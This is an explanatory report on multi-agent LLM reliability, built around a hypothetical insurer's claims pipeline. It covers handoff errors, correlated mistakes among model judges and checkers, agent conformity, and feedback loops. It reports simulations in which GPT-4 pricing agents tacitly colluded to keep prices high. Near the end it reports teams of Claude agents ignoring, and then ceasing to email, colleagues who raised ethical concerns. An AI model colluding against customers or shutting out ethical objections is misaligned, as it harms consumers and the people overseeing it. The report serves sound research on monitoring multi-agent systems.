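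Withheld information made up less than 1% of failures, which seems surprisingly low. Perhaps labellers can easily see when an agent repeats a step but not when it omits information. Repeated steps were the most common failure, at about 16%. Cemri and colleagues attribute more than two-fifths of all failures to system design, including cases where agents did not recognise when to stop. Better handoffs would not necessarily fix these failures.

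The percentages are shares of the failures found, so the insurer cannot use them as the chance that a claim will go wrong. A later paper, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), has a similar limit because it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It helps explain how a misunderstanding spreads, but it does not show how often the same misunderstanding occurs in discussions that reach the right answer.

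An error is easier to trace when researchers plant it, because they know where it started. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a false statement into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In systems arranged as a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. But an agent may trust its instructions more than a message from another agent, so an error an agent makes on its own might not spread as reliably.

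Later agents can also make a weak result look stronger. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. A person who saw only the final number would have had no reason to doubt it.

### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

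Kim and colleagues tested whether some arrangements of agents limit the spread of errors better than others. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In independent groups, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised groups had an orchestrator that checked the other agents' work, decentralised groups debated, and hybrid groups did both. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget.

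The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a centralised group, because agents could research company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the rate fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 28.2% for centralised groups and 17.0% for independent agents. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A group gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting agent had anything useful to do. The messages between them used up budget that the group needed for the task.

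The study's best-known finding is that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised groups by 4.4. These factors estimate how much extra computing work resulted from coordination failures, not how much more often tasks failed. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent agents on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as often.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes this mistake by treating 17.2 as a ratio of failure probabilities. One of its own theorems limits that ratio to the number of agents, which was at most four in Kim and colleagues' main experiments. After accounting for other differences between the arrangements, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the amplification factor alone and success.

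The breakdown by type of error is more useful to the insurer. Agents working alone failed to use information they already had at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%. An orchestrator that combined and checked the outputs reduced this to 8.3%. Numerical errors, such as rounding and unit mistakes, fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. Hybrid groups made more numerical errors than single agents did, and 12.4% of their errors came from coordination, for example when one agent misinterpreted another's message.

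Checking helped on some tasks but hurt on others, so centralised groups succeeded on 46.3% of tasks overall, about the same as single agents at 46.6%. The insurer's orchestrator might not provide even the benefits, because its job is to open cases and assign work. If the insurer wants it to compare the final payment with the original claim, someone has to give it that task and the documents it needs.

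### What structured handoffs fix

In a structured handoff, an agent passes on named fields in a fixed format, which ordinary software can check before the next agent receives them. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compared structured handoffs with plain ones. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw that answer and worked on the problem, and a critic reviewed or changed the result. In the plain version, each agent received the question and the current answer and returned a new answer. The structured version validated each output, passed it on in a consistent format and showed the critic both earlier answers.

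Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for four of them, on 127 programming questions and 283 logic questions.

| Planner, executor, critic | Programming, plain | Programming, structured | Logic, plain | Logic, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.7 | 99.2 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
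| Claude in every role | 61.4 | 97.6 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o in every role | 73.2 | 89.0 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Gemini in every role | 99.2 | 99.2 | 81.3 | 85.2 |

The gain of almost 28 percentage points in the top row probably came from preventing new errors rather than correcting existing ones. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly, so the plain chain started with almost nothing to correct. It ended close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o, its last agent, achieved alone. The later agents had evidently replaced many right answers with wrong ones. Structure prevented this and brought the group back to the accuracy Gemini achieved alone. On the logic questions, where the difficulty lay more in the reasoning, structure changed the results by less than four points in every combination.

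Barrak's counts also give a rough idea of how often agents catch mistakes. As planner on a set of exam questions, GPT-4o made 213 mistakes across two structured chains, but only 84 final answers were wrong. Later agents must therefore have fixed at least 60% of its mistakes, far more than the 10% assumed in the calculation above. On the logic questions, it made 162 mistakes and 136 final answers were wrong, so the counts only show that later agents fixed at least 16%. An insurer should therefore measure the catch rate c on its own claims instead of using a figure from elsewhere.

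The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the format. It also used multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, unlike disputed claims. The structured chains cost about two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer, with a typical response time of 20 to 25 seconds in the slower setups.

Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) reports errors from AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on a small language model. Depending on the benchmark, 22% to 57% of its failures occurred because the model did not produce the required format. Stronger models should make fewer of these errors. Software can detect a format error and request a new message, whereas a plausible summary with a missing fact passes unnoticed.

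In the grocery example, the insurer could require a vehicle-use field in the summary that accepts only "private", "commercial" or "not stated". If the use was not stated, the intake agent would have to ask the driver. Separate fields for tax and the deductible would prevent the confusion over "net". Each entry could also point to the passage or photograph it came from, which would help investigators find where a mistake began.

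But if the intake agent wrongly enters "private", the software will accept it, just as it will accept the price that includes the old scratch, because that is a valid number. Formal contracts between agents can impose stricter conditions than a format can, but someone still has to think of those conditions. Because these checks can miss errors, it makes sense to pass on the original documents along with the fields, at least to whichever agent makes the final check.

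### Would better models solve the problem?

A model vendor could fairly object that much of this evidence is old. Cemri and colleagues worked mainly with models of GPT-4o's generation, and the newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiments were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models have improved a great deal since. If each of the insurer's agents made a mistake on 0.2% of claims instead of 2%, only about 1% of claims would end up wrong, even without correction.

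Nobody appears to have repeated either study in full with models from late 2026. Kim and colleagues tested some newer models on one of their six benchmarks, which involves searching the web, and found that the same arrangements tended to do best. This gives some support to their method of choosing an arrangement, but it is weak evidence about how often the newest agents fail at handoffs.

The best recent evidence concerns single models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer easily, asking each question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. If they answered all four questions in a group four times each, their estimated chance of getting all 16 answers right averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%.

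These figures partly support both sides. Consistency is improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the stricter measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. But models with high accuracy on a single try can still differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

They also show that multiplying success rates can underestimate the overall success rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its 97.8% accuracy would have implied a score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, on the stricter measure. It scored much higher because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. For the insurer, this could mean that fewer claims go wrong than multiplying the success rates would suggest. Those that do may be harder to correct, since running the same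 agent again will often produce the same mistake.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions because they had made earlier models fail, and each required only a single response. The scores therefore don't predict the error rate on ordinary insurance claims or measure handoffs between agents, but the kinds of mistake are still relevant. About 73% of the wrong answers resulted from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. In the claims system, the intake agent examines the photographs and passes only a written summary to the coverage agent, which therefore can't check the photographs if the intake agent misjudges which door is dented.

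Better models also cannot recover information that never reaches them. If the summary omits the grocery delivery, even a perfect coverage agent can only ask about it or guess. A stronger model might ask more often, but the insurer could get much of the same benefit by making the field compulsory.

Cemri and colleagues found that design changes alone can considerably improve the performance of ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates a software company. With the underlying model unchanged, clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points in a separate trial. The experiment does not establish their broader claim that better models will not be enough on their own, because they did not test whether a much stronger model would have made these changes unnecessary.

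Stronger models might instead remove the need for several agents. Kim and colleagues found that the benefits of a group tended to disappear once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. An insurer with a capable enough model could let one agent handle both intake and coverage, so the driver's account wouldn't have to be summarized between the two steps. The insurer would probably still want a separate payment agent, for the same reason that companies don't let one employee both approve and pay a bill. However capable the model, the insurer's agents would also still have to exchange information with those of the repair shops, which have an interest in the result.

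## Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

Suppose the insurer responds to errors in handoffs by having three new agents review every payment, and pays only if all three approve. The agents share one vendor's model. If they tend to miss the same faults, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a claim is sound than it seems.

### What a shared cause does to three checks

Suppose each of three checking agents misses 10% of faulty claims. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faulty claims, so the insurer pays one in every 1,000.

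Reliability engineers are wary of this calculation because of common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness. Two backup pumps offer little protection against a flood if they stand in the same basement. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It divides each part's failures into a share β, whose causes disable all the parts at once, and a remainder, whose causes affect one part at a time. If each check misses a fraction q of faulty claims, then

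P(all three miss) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]³.

With q = 10% and β = 60%, the first term is 6% and the second is less than 0.01%, so the insurer now pays about 60 of every 1,000 faulty claims. The value of β is illustrative, and the insurer would have to measure its own. A fourth agent of the same kind would barely help, because the shared causes would make it miss the same claims. Halving every agent's miss rate would reduce the share of faulty claims paid to about 3%.

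The insurer also wants to know how far to trust an approved claim. Suppose 5% of claims are faulty and the agents never reject a good one. Of every 10,000 claims that a single agent approves, about 52 are faulty. Requiring approval from three independent agents would reduce that to fewer than one, but with β at 60%, about 31 would remain.

The model is crude because it ignores the possibility that a shared cause makes two agents fail but not the third. Engineers who assess nuclear plants mostly use more detailed versions that allow for this.

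Agents can agree on a wrong answer in two ways. They may share a weakness from the start because they run on the same model, had similar training or saw the same incomplete evidence. They may also start with different answers and give way to one another in discussion. Reid and colleagues list these as separate failures, "monoculture collapse" and "conformity bias". Preventing the agents from communicating stops conformity but doesn't remove a weakness they already share.

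### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

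Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, several points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Programs from the two universities shared faults with each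 other, so a common teacher could not explain them.

Knight and Leveson suggested that people working separately may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. They had tested only one small program and did not conclude that the method never works. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method is attracting interest again now that language models have made extra versions easy to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The insurer has more reason to worry than the supporters did, because its three checking agents have much more in common than the experiment's 27 students did.

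### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

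That 60% matches the number in the example above, but it is not the beta factor. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often they were wrong together. If agents can only approve or reject, any two that miss the same faulty claim have both approved it, so they agree 100% of the time in such cases, even if their misses are independent. To estimate β, the insurer needs to know how many of one agent's misses the others share.

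Several later studies counted joint failures directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

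Kohli summarises such dependence as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of models and ρ the average correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The questions were ones on which people often disagree, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

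The problem persists in newer, more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

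Legal questions are closer to the coverage agent's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It had three leading models check whether agents' work met written criteria. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The overlap was low partly because one model tended to be too strict on the coding tasks and the other two too lenient. An insurer trying to stop bad payments cares mainly about overlap among the lenient errors, which could be higher. Still, the result shows that β depends heavily on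 the task, and that a figure from sentence puzzles may not apply to insurance claims.

### Agents that give way to one another

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give a plainly wrong answer after hearing everyone else in the room give it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted the experiment to four small open models. Of the factual questions, they kept only those a model answered correctly on its own. They then asked the model each question again after showing it the same wrong answer from up to nine other participants.

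The models switched to the wrong answer more often as the number of participants grew. When the participants gave a mixture of wrong answers, one model's accuracy barely changed, which suggests that unanimity, rather than the discussion itself, caused the switch. Models also tended to conform more on questions where a second opinion would be most useful. They switched more often when they had been less confident at first, and one model, examined across 57 subjects, conformed most in those where it was least accurate.

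*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested harder reasoning questions and larger models. Six scripted peers answered before the model. The table gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong with the peers present.

| Model | Peers give a wrong answer | Peers give a wrong answer after several right ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
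| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Average of five large models | 23.5% | 31.3% |

A good record therefore made the peers more persuasive when they were wrong. Weng and colleagues also report an average of 47.2% on the same measure for a test in which the peers started out wrong and then gave the right answer. But a model that rejects their correct answer is showing distrust, not conformity.

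Asking an agent whether it yielded to the group is not much use. In 253 of the 260 cases examined, Qwen2 72B denied that the group had influenced it. Telling models to double-check their answers had mixed results. In the test with trusted peers, the instruction cut Llama 3 70B's rate of yielding from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

These models are now about two years old, and facing six peers who all make the same mistake is an unusually severe test. Larger models were generally more independent, so current ones may give in less often. The insurer can check this by running its own checking agents twice, once alone and once after seeing one another's verdicts, and counting how many right answers become wrong.

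### When the validator uses a model as judge

Validators often have one language model grade another's work, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grading model may share the faults it is supposed to find. Suppose the coverage agent is wrong on 40 of its 1,000 test claims, and a grader running on the same model accepts half of those errors. The validator sees 20 errors and records a 98% success rate, when the true rate is 96%.

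Kim, Garg and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

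A panel of judges can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten judges compare two versions of an agent on 100 claims, they cast 1,000 votes, but the sample is still only 100 claims. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a statistically significant winner, while a test that counted each case once did not.

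### Making the checks less alike

Buying models from several vendors is the obvious remedy, but its benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula to explain why. If two checks miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

In one test, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If both models miss 10%, switching to a model from another family reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the replacement misses 15%, joint misses are 4.3%, so switching doesn't help. The measured differences were also small. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second way of reading the models' internal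 activity, same-family pairs accepted 8.4% and mixed pairs 8.9%.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a test with 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's leading model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. The experiment was also small, and many records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output.

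Changing the model does not help if the agents share incomplete evidence. In the grocery example, three checking agents from three vendors would all miss the paid delivery if they read only the intake agent's summary. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that someone who sees only the reports cannot distinguish independent confirmation from copies of one source. Giving one checking agent the driver's account may therefore help more than adding a second vendor.

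Having the agents answer before they see one another's verdicts removes conformity and probably loses few of the benefits of discussion. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the gains from debate among models come largely from the vote, not from the exchange of arguments.

Ordinary code does not share a language model's blind spots, so it can check that the deductible was subtracted once, that the policy was in force and that the shop's bank account has not changed since the last payment. But a mistake in the specification can affect both the code and the agents. If the insurer's rules are wrong about sales tax, a program that follows them will approve the same wrong amount as the agents.

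Human reviewers are more expensive, but there is some evidence that their errors are less alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. People can review only a sample of claims. If the insurer sends them only the claims on which the agents disagree, they will never see a fault that all the agents missed. The sample therefore has to include some randomly chosen unanimous approvals, and the reviewers should decide before they see the agents' verdicts.

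### How to measure joint failure

A validator can estimate how often agents fail together by testing them on claims with known faults, some taken from past audits and some planted. Each checking agent reviews every claim alone, and the validator records which faults it misses. Suppose there are 300 faulty claims, each agent misses about 30, and all three miss the same 12. The joint miss rate is 4%, compared with 0.1% if the misses were independent, and β, the share of an agent's misses common to all three, is roughly 12/30, or 40%. With only 12 joint misses, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is wide, from about 2% to 7%.

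The validator has to count the claims that all three agents missed, because comparing the agents in pairs does not show how often all three fail together. Suppose each agent misses 100 of 1,000 faulty claims and each pair shares 40 misses. All three agents fail together on 40 claims if every pair shares the same 40, but on none if each pair shares a different 40. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than double the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures.

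Even if the three agents never failed together on the 300 claims, their true joint miss rate could still be as high as 1%. To support the original figure of 0.1%, the validator would need to test about 3,000 faulty claims and find no joint misses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify an assumption of independence at the far higher reliability that life-critical software needs.

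Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the validator should compare the result with the human review of unanimous approvals. If reviewers find faults in 5 of 500 such claims, the insurer can directly estimate how often three approvals are wrong without assuming anything about β.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. The validator separately asks each agent to judge two opposite statements, such as "the policy covers this loss" and "the policy does not cover this loss". If two agents accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because the check misses cases where both agents accept the false statement and reject the true one. Without an answer key, the validator cannot distinguish those agents from two that are right.

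## How feedback between sound agents produces system failures

Two agents form a feedback loop when one agent's output changes what the other does and the response returns to the first as input. A validator who tests either agent alone never sees the loop, so they may learn little about how the agent will behave in use. This problem is separate from shared blind spots, which can make agents fail together even if they don't react to one another.

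### How a textbook came to cost $23 million

In the spring of 2011, a biologist tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, who headed the biologist's laboratory, watched the prices of the new copies until he understood the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

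Eisen guessed that profnath probably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, and that bordeebook may not have owned a copy, so it had to charge enough to buy profnath's and resell it. Each rule looks harmless when the other seller's price is fixed. If the rival always charges $50, profnath's rule gives $49.92 and bordeebook's gives $63.53, no matter how often a tester repeats the trial.

Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 in each round, an increase of about 27% a day. Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57 on the second day, and eight more rounds at that rate give $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's fell to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times as much, so its rule was apparently still running.

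### When a loop settles and when it grows

Let p be profnath's price and q bordeebook's, with multipliers a and b. In round t, profnath sets pₜ = a qₜ₋₁ and bordeebook then sets qₜ = b pₜ. Therefore

qₜ = ab qₜ₋₁ = (ab)ᵗ q₀.

Prices grow without limit if the product of the two sellers' multipliers, ab, is above 1, stay constant if it equals 1, and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Since profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, any mark-up above about 0.17% by bordeebook would have made prices climb. Neither seller could have calculated the product from its own multiplier alone, even if it had measured that multiplier perfectly.

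Most pricing rules also depend on something outside the loop, such as the seller's costs. If profnath adds a fixed amount c to its price and bordeebook adds d, then for positive multipliers with ab below 1 the prices settle, and bordeebook's ends at

q* = (bc + d) / (1 − ab).

A loop can therefore be stable and still produce a bad price. When ab is 0.5, the loop doubles the effect of the fixed amounts, and when ab is 0.9, it multiplies that effect by ten. For nonlinear rules, a and b are the slopes of the two responses near the resting point, and small disturbances die out if the absolute value of ab is below 1. With more than two agents, an engineer puts all the slopes in a matrix and checks that all its eigenvalues have absolute values below 1.

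The insurer could create a slower version of the same loop. Suppose its intake agent accepts any estimate up to 5% above the last price it accepted for the same repair, and a shop's agent always quotes 4% above that price. A $1,000 bumper repair then costs about $1,600 after 12 more repairs. Every estimate passes the intake agent's check, and every payment is far below the $5,000 limit. The insurer could break the loop by comparing estimates with a parts catalogue, whose prices don't change when the intake agent accepts a high estimate.

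### Prices that rise without an agreement

A feedback loop can also harm customers when no multiplier is too large. Firms that compete day after day may keep prices high because each expects its rivals to match any cut. Economists call this tacit collusion if the firms do it without communicating. Software can make tacit collusion easier, because when a program matches a price cut within minutes, the firm that cut its price has little time to win customers.

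The best real-market evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no record of which stations used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in several ways within a few weeks, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they reacted to competitors. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

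Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, estimated that margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) rose by roughly 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

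A validator who tested the pricing software at one station while people still set prices at the competing station would probably have found nothing wrong. Even with software at both stations, a short trial would have missed the rise in margins. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software.

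The researchers inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software, so they may have misclassified some. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. They knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. The software was not based on language models.

The evidence on pricing by language models comes only from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first tested several models as monopolists and chose GPT-4 because it did best. They then put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms for 42 runs of 300 rounds each. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate.

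Prices ended up above the competitive level, where neither firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. With a prompt that stressed profit, the firms together earned almost as much as a single owner of both would have. A prompt that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, it charged more, which suggests that this concern helped keep prices up. They found the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.2. GPT-4 had qualified for the experiment by passing the solo test, but that test did not show how it would price against a rival.

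The outcome also depends on what information the agents receive. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive level. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects, though each version had only five runs and the results varied widely.

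*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between simulated agents weakened their coordination. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, because the larger agent could set prices that the smaller one followed.

An insurer that wants to avoid this among its repair shops should therefore be careful about what it publishes. A live list of every shop's accepted prices would help the insurer's staff spot expensive repairs, but would also give the shops' agents the kind of history that kept prices high in Bichler and colleagues' simulations.

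### Shared resources and simultaneous reactions

Agents can also overload a resource they share. Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, and its human adjusters can check 100. The intake, coverage and fraud agents each refer a different 4% of claims to the adjusters. The adjusters could easily handle 40 referrals from one agent, but the three agents together send 120, so the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 1,000 claims after 50 working days. If the agents resend unanswered claims, the backlog grows faster. A business unit that makes its agent more cautious gets all the extra protection but shares the delay with the other units, so each unit has a reason to refer too much.

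There is less evidence of this among language-model agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) reports that a simulated community of agents with limited resources shifted from cooperation to betrayal. But the researchers produced the shift by changing how much the agents valued benevolence, so the experiment doesn't establish that well-behaved agents will exhaust a common supply.

Synchronised reactions can cause failures even when agents aren't competing. Suppose the intake agent sends each car to whichever of two shops has the shorter queue, according to a list that updates overnight. Monday's 100 cars all go to one shop, and Tuesday's all go to the other. Every booking is correct according to the list, yet each shop alternates between being overloaded and idle. Splitting the bookings at random would work better, as would updating the list after each booking. Stock exchanges face a more dangerous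 version when many programs sell at once, which is one reason they have circuit breakers that pause trading.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes similar herding among agents that trade electricity, but the scenario is hypothetical and the paper does not test it with an experiment.

### Agents that look unbiased alone

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how groups of agents settle on a shared name. At each step of the simulation, two of 24 agents were paired at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and the instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four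 models tested, all the agents agreed on one letter within about 15 "population rounds", each made up of many pairings.

Some letters won much more often than others. The two Llama 3 models already favoured certain letters on their first move, so this is unsurprising for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no statistically significant preference on that move, but groups of them still favoured particular letters.

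To find where the bias came from, the researchers compared one model's choices in two-letter games after pairs of histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. After one history, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time, but after its mirror image it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. For an unbiased agent, the two figures would have been equal. The individual agent was therefore biased, but the bias appeared only when it had a history to respond to, so tests with an empty memory could not reveal it.

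*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and repeated its usual outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, answers that the concern is important but does not rule out genuine group dynamics, which differed from model to model. The dispute matters more to social scientists than to the insurer, because if its agents settle on a bad habit, it loses the same money whether the habit came from their interaction or their training data.

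A group's final opinion can depend on how its members' opinions are split at the start. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) simulated 50 agents choosing between two opinions. From an even split, the group consistently moved towards one opinion, but it moved towards the other when a large enough majority held that opinion at the start. A validator who tested only even splits would have predicted the wrong result for those cases.

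Single-agent tests can still help predict group behaviour. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) predicted it quite accurately from tests of one agent at a time. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. On one sparse network, when 1.6% of agents shared a post about gun rights at the start, it spread to about 73%.

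To predict such jumps, the researchers queried a single agent 200 times for each combination of the number of accounts it followed and the number that had shared a post. The agent's decision depended on the number of accounts it followed as well as the proportion that had shared. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post almost never shared it, but one that saw 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of accounts were inaccurate, while those that included it closely matched the full simulations, including the points at which sharing suddenly jumped.

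This is the strongest evidence that one can learn about a group from its members. But it comes from one small open model, and the agents had no memory and made each decision as a separate query. An agent in the network therefore answered the same question it had answered in the test. The repair shops' agents remember past negotiations and change their tactics, so the insurer could not list all the situations in advance.

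### Teams that choose differently from their members

Two linked studies compare the same models alone and in teams on office work, using test tasks rather than live deployments. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten consulting assignments and two programming tasks, all of which put business goals in conflict with ethics. One programming task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating everyone would cost too much.

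Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals but worse on ethics than a single agent using the same model. On some consulting assignments, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them. The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows how far teams fell below single agents on an ethics score from 0 to 1.

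| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
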